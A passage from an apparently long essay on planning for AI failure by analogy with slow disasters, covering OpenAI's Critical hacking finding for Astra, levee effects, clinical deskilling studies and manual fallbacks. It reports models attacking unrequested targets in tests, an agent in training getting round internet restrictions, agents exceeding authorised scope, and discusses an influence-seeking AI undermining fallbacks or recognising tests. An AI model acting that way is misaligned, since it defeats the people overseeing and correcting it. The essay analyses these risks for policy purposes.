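OpenAI's trigger points are levels of dangerous capability, with Critical above High. In February 2026 it treated a new model as High for hacking for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out Critical for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, about seven months after it first used the High level for hacking, it announced that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years, and a change this fast could have happened entirely between two checks.

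OpenAI acted before the final finding. In August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also kept its largest planned training run of one kind on hold until 28 August. This is how a trigger point should work, since the company responded to a reading that might have indicated danger.

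The finding didn't stop the release, and OpenAI began giving selected organisations access to Astra two days later. Only a small group of testers got its full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Those restrictions may be enough, but they depend on the safeguards working. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In fully simulated tests, Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

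Later in September, OpenAI announced a broader halt, saying it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Press Trust of India reported that this followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. By the end of the month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

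OpenAI can evidently stop valuable work when it is worried enough. But it responded to a model reaching the highest level on its own scale by restricting the release, while by one account it paused work much more widely after an agent got past its internet restrictions. If incidents trigger the strongest responses, staged plans are a poor fit for gradual failure, which may not produce incidents. Both companies' levels also describe what a model can do, so they wouldn't reflect gradual delegation.

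### The cost of acting too early

The Thames also shows why planners shouldn't always build for the worst case straight away. When the planners began, they used 4.2 metres by 2100 as the worst plausible rise in extreme water levels. Reeder and Ranger reported that further research lowered this to 2.7 metres, with about 90 cm as the most likely figure. The investments cost up to £9 billion and would be hard to reverse. If London had built for 4.2 metres immediately, it might have spent billions on protection it would never need. Because the planners had committed only to the first steps, the new estimate didn't change any of their near-term decisions.

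Early action against AI risks could be wasteful in the same way, and it could also target the wrong problem. The calculation above assumed that acting now always works. If it fails in some harmful cases, its expected cost rises, because people then bear the harm as well as the 10 for acting. To beat the waiting cost of 12.8, the early measure has to work in at least 86% of harmful cases. People who restrict AI before understanding how it might cause harm may not succeed that often. A restriction that turned out to be pointless would also mean losing whatever the technology could have done in the meantime, and might leave people less willing to accept later restrictions.

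Haasnoot and colleagues cite David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that when people don't know what side effects a new technology will have, they should keep their decisions correctable, monitor the effects widely and stay flexible. This favours early measures that people can undo. A delay in giving AI systems control over prescriptions can end the following year if it proves unnecessary, but restoring doctors' control after a decade of AI prescribing would be much harder.

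Some early spending makes waiting safer without committing anyone to the full response. Suppose that preparation raised the share of harmful cases with a visible sign from 60% to 90%, and the success rate of the late remedy from 70% to 90%. Waiting would then cost 5.6 instead of 12.8, and would beat acting now as long as the preparation cost less than 4.4. For AI, such preparation might include giving an outside body access to the indicators, rehearsing the shutdown of systems that hospitals or banks use, and passing laws that set out in advance what happens at each trigger point. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so legislators have precedents to build on. A law that applied to every developer would also remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge, at least where that law applied.

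Agreeing on the response before anyone needs it would help most. Companies can stop a training run in a day, but governments can take years to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. If a dangerous quantity doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold if the response took two years, but only 19% if the response took one month.

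## Does reducing vulnerability work against any source?

Even a response agreed in advance can fail if people have prepared for the wrong danger. Disaster planners avoid this by reducing vulnerability. A hospital with a generator on its roof can keep operating whether a flood, a heatwave or a saboteur cuts off the power, so nobody has to predict which it will be. Of the lessons from slow disasters, this one seems the most likely to apply to AI failure, whatever the cause.

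### One set of preparations for every emergency

Emergency planners call the general version the all-hazards approach. A city prepares things that help in floods, epidemics and bombings alike, such as spare hospital beds, a warning system and a clear chain of command, instead of writing a separate plan for each. According to Zhuang and Bier, the approach leaves out attackers' reactions and concentrates more on emergency response than on prevention.

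Zhuang and Bier's own model also gives a reason to favour it. In one example, a defender with a single site does best by spending one unit to protect it against attack and nothing to protect it against natural disasters. Zhuang and Bier then add a second site, which the attacker values thirty times as much. The attacker loses interest in the first site, and the defender now does best by spending 0.4 units to protect the first site against natural disasters and 0.5 to protect the second against attack. Because attackers can switch targets, strengthening many of them is often poor value. Zhuang and Bier suggested that the US Department of Homeland Security might have put too much emphasis on terrorism. They made an exception for measures that protect every target at once, such as intelligence and border security.

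Neglecting prevention would be a serious mistake with AI. Emergency plans assume that people will still be in charge after the disaster. A city can recover from a flood, but people who had permanently lost the ability to overrule AI systems couldn't carry out a recovery plan that depended on overruling them.

### Protection that invites more building

Protection can also make people more vulnerable. The American geographer Gilbert White argued in 1945 that flood defences were encouraging people to settle on flood plains, which researchers now call the levee effect. A levee, or embankment, keeps out smaller floods, so the land behind it looks safe and people build there. A flood big enough to overcome the levee then reaches far more property than it would have before.

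Suppose a river floods a growing town once every 20 years on average, and a levee reduces this to once every 200 years.

| | Loss in one flood | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| No levee | £10 million | £500,000 |
| Levee, no new building | £10 million | £50,000 |
| Levee, five times as much property | £50 million | £250,000 |
| Levee, twenty times as much property | £200 million | £1 million |

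Even with five times as much property behind it, the levee still halves the average loss, but a flood that gets through does five times the damage. The town might reasonably accept this, because people benefit from living there and some would have built there anyway. But its emergency services may be ready only for the £10 million flood that older residents remember.

After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965, the federal government strengthened the levees, and developers built on low-lying land behind them. When levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, water covered about 80% of the city.

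Reservoirs can have a similar effect during droughts. Suppose a city needs 100 units of water a year and a drought cuts its river supply to 60. A reservoir holding 80 units covers the shortfall for two years. If reliable water encourages the city to grow until it needs 140 units, the same reservoir lasts one year. In the second year of drought the city is 80 units short, twice the shortage it would have had with no reservoir and no growth. Its residents may also have no experience of rationing.

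### Skills that people stop practising

AI that usually works could encourage the same dependence. A hospital whose diagnostic software fails one day a year has little reason to employ enough doctors to manage without it, so the more reliable the software becomes, the worse a failure may be. Relying on AI might also weaken people's skills, whereas a levee doesn't weaken the houses behind it.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors,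 who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave it as about 6%.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland had also suspended its bowel screening programme, which gave the clinics room for other patients, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. According to Science Media Centre España (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile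 with a loss of skill.

Another reason for caution is that even on days when the doctors had AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced, although chance could explain the difference. If the drop was real and AI helps at all, either the doctors had lost so much skill that the help didn't make up for it, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

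A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no lasting loss of skill. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
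| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. The measure was cruder than the Polish one because doctors judged polyp size by eye. Also, three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggested for this reason that any loss of skill might be temporary. The Polish conditions are closer to a sudden failure, and the Norwegian ones to a planned withdrawal. A hospital that lost its AI overnight might do badly for a few weeks and then recover, so its plans should cover those weeks.

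People who are still learning a skill may be more at risk, because they can fail to acquire it at all. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers a series of fraction problems. Some could ask an AI assistant for help until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. Those who had used AI then solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for a control group. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI helped weak participants pass that check.

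In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before offering any help, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Most participants in the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower score.

Other experiments also suggest that using AI can weaken people's skills, with exceptions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 software developers learned something new with or without AI, and those who had used it scored 17% lower on a later test without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, though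 weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a tutoring system designed to guide students largely avoided the harm an unrestricted chatbot did to their mathematics, and that another experiment found no later loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards, though it covered only six doctors.

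There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI gives them the answers, at least in the short term. The evidence for experienced professionals is weak, and none of these studies shows what happens after ten years. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation. The levee effect could occur even without any loss of skill, because a hospital with half as many radiologists can't do the same work by hand, however good they are.

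### Ways to adapt and what they cost

Climate policy distinguishes between cutting emissions and adapting to the warming that happens anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction to AI. It argues that controlling which systems developers build will become harder as costs fall, so society should also prepare for the systems that those controls fail to stop. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

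Bernardi and colleagues looked for three points where people could intervene: avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against the first harm if the use happens anyway, and remedying what follows. One of their examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, in which the harmful use is growing reliance on AI.

- Avoidance could mean keeping AI out of important roles until it passes trials, as new medicines must.
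- Defence could mean requiring human approval for important decisions and auditing them.
- Remedy could mean an agency with the power to remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities act against companies.

Bernardi and colleagues offered these as illustrations and didn't assess their merits. Human approval may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors even though they were trained to use AI. The proposed agency would also need people who could take over the work of any system it removed. Both measures therefore depend on human abilities that reliance on AI might reduce.

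A manual fallback keeps that ability available. A hospital could keep only enough staff to treat emergency patients by hand and postpone the rest, but it would still be paying for capacity it rarely used. Bernardi and colleagues recommended similar preparations for cyberattacks, including backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

Keeping people in practice can harm health as well as cost money. Sánchez reports on a Swedish breast-screening trial in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut scan-reading work by 44%. A clinic that read one scan in five without AI would lose a fifth of that saving. At the trial's rates, it would also find about 28 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women screened. The clinic could probably avoid most of that harm by asking radiologists to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's,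 but it would then save less time.

Using several suppliers protects against the failure of one, but the protection is weaker when their failures can share a cause. Suppose each of two AI suppliers is unavailable on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both are unavailable on the same day about once in 27 years. If a tenth of each supplier's failures have a shared cause, such as a cloud provider that both use, this happens about once every two and a half years. A second supplier also requires another contract and another system for staff to learn.

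Delegation is easier to reverse if it has an end date. A government could let an AI system decide benefit claims for a year at a time, and renew the arrangement only if officials showed in a drill that they could take the work back. The government would have to pay for the drills, keep records in a form that people could use, and maintain some of the old system. A business that took the same precautions would have higher costs than a competitor that didn't.

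Just as a levee can encourage people to build on a floodplain, a fallback may make managers feel safe handing more decisions to AI, until there are more than the fallback can handle. One way to prevent this is to delegate no more work to AI than staff managed in the last drill. This limit would sometimes be expensive, because it would stop an organisation from expanding a service that was working well.

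### An opponent that looks for gaps

Some of these protections can conflict when there is an opponent. Using two suppliers makes a complete outage less likely because both have to fail, but an attacker who wants to steal data or alter decisions may need to break into only one system. If each supplier's system has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, using both gives nearly a 2% chance that at least one does. A hospital could reduce this risk by keeping the second system disconnected until it was needed, but switching to it would then take longer.

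The fallback also has to be something the opponent can't tamper with. A drought can't alter an emergency plan, but an AI system with wide access to a hospital's computers might alter the patient records that staff would need to work without it. Offline copies would help, as long as staff checked them regularly. Neglecting one part could make the whole fallback fail, as it could with defences spread across several sites.

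An influence-seeking system of the kind Christiano described might simply be useful, without interfering with the fallback. Officials who reviewed its contract each year would see good results and have little reason to take the work back. The system could also argue truthfully that unaided practice costs money and misses cancers. The people who approve the budget for drills should therefore get advice from someone other than the system.

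Reducing vulnerability still helps against an opponent. A working fallback limits the damage from an attack just as it does from a power cut, and it may make the attack less worthwhile. Bernardi and colleagues pointed out that military strategists distinguish between deterring an opponent by threatening punishment and deterring it by making success harder. Making success harder works even if an AI system doesn't fear punishment, but a fallback can't help if people lose the ability to run it.

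### What to publish

A flood map shows which streets are likely to flood, so buyers can avoid them, builders can raise floors and insurers can set prices. Publishing the map can upset landowners, as North Carolina's sea-level forecast did, but flood maps and drought warnings don't make the hazards worse.

The equivalent for AI would be a map of which hospitals, banks and government offices could no longer do their work without AI. Voters and legislators would need something like this to judge whether delegation had gone too far. But criminals, hostile governments and perhaps misaligned AI systems could use the same map to find where a failure would do the most damage.

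Zhuang and Bier argued that openness about defences can instead deter an attacker, as did Brown and Cox. The single-site version of Zhuang and Bier's model, with the same damage probability formula as before, shows how large the benefit might be. Suppose the attacker values the damage at 25 and the defender would lose 500.

| | Defence | Attacker's effort | Probability of damage | Defender's total expected cost |
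|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can't see the defence | 1.27 | 0.11 | 0.5% | 3.6 |
| Attacker sees the defence first | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The defender spends only slightly more in the second case, but the attacker gives up. Spending 1.5 in secret wouldn't deter the attacker. If the attacker gave up, the defender could save money by quietly cutting the defence, and the attacker would expect that.

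This kind of deterrence could work on people who planned to exploit a country's dependence on AI, but it is much less certain to work on an AI system. Details of tests and drills could also end up in later models' training data, as the stories about Sydney did, and make the tests easier for those models to recognise.

A hospital could therefore announce that it has a fallback and practises using it, while withholding the details of any drill that failed. Independent inspectors would need to see everything, because a hospital or its AI supplier could otherwise use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. Software researchers who find a flaw commonly give the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair it before they publish the details. A similar deadline for failed drills would give the hospital time to fix the problem and a reason not to delay.
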